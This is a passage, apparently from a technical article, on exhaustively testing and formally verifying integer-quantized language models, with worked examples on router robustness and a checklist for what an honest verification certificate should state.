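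First, a developer could run an integer model on every permitted prompt. For example, a form with three menus of 20 options each allows 8,000 prompts. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, and each reply must be on an approved list. At the speeds Solberg reports for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, generating 100 tokens for each of 8,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens would take about three hours on one graphics processor. If every reply passed, the property would hold for all permitted inputs on any machine that computes the integer function correctly. With floating point, the result might not hold even on the same server under a different load.

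Second, a verifier could check a single component. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router reads 2,048 numbers and picks 8 of 128 sub-networks. In Sable's version, the router's scores are rounded sums of integers. Suppose sub-network *a* leads *b* by 90,000 before rounding, and each input may change by at most 1. The lead can shrink by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the router's weights for *a* and *b*. If that sum is 60,000, a lead of at least 30,000 remains. With a rounding step of 1,024, *a* is certain to stay ahead, provided the row's scale does not change and the scores do not saturate. Comparing the 8 chosen sub-networks with the other 120 takes 960 such calculations and does not require a solver.

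Verifying a small classifier that screens the model's hidden states for dangerous requests would be harder but perhaps feasible. With 5,120 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the classifier would have about 512,000 weights, fewer than the largest 8-bit network verified so far. But the proof would cover a region of hidden states, and nobody knows how to describe the region that corresponds to all dangerous requests.

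### What an honest certificate would state

A reader can judge a certificate only if it identifies the function, the inputs and the strength of the claim. For the form with three menus, it might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the stored integers and of every scale and lookup table |
| Kernel | Version of the integer function, highest-scoring token always chosen, at most 100 tokens |
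| Hardware | The processor used for the test, and the others on which the output bits were identical |
| Input set | The 8,000 prompts as token numbers, including the hidden system prompt |
| Property | Every reply matches an entry on the attached list |
| Kind of guarantee | Exhaustive test, which relies on the software and hardware working correctly |

The hashes must come from a source other than the server under test. Otherwise, Solberg notes, a server that supplies its own lookup tables could choose a different function and prove that one instead. The input set should exclude prompts for which the function is undefined. Sable's function is undefined if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but he can't rule one out.

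The last item varies most between methods. For a Sable proof, it would be "this reply only, assuming the cryptography is secure". For Calver's system, it would be "each attention result, compared with the same routine on 16-bit data", and for a random sample, "at most 1.4% failures on last month's traffic, with 95% confidence". A label such as "verified 4-bit model" gives only part of the first item.
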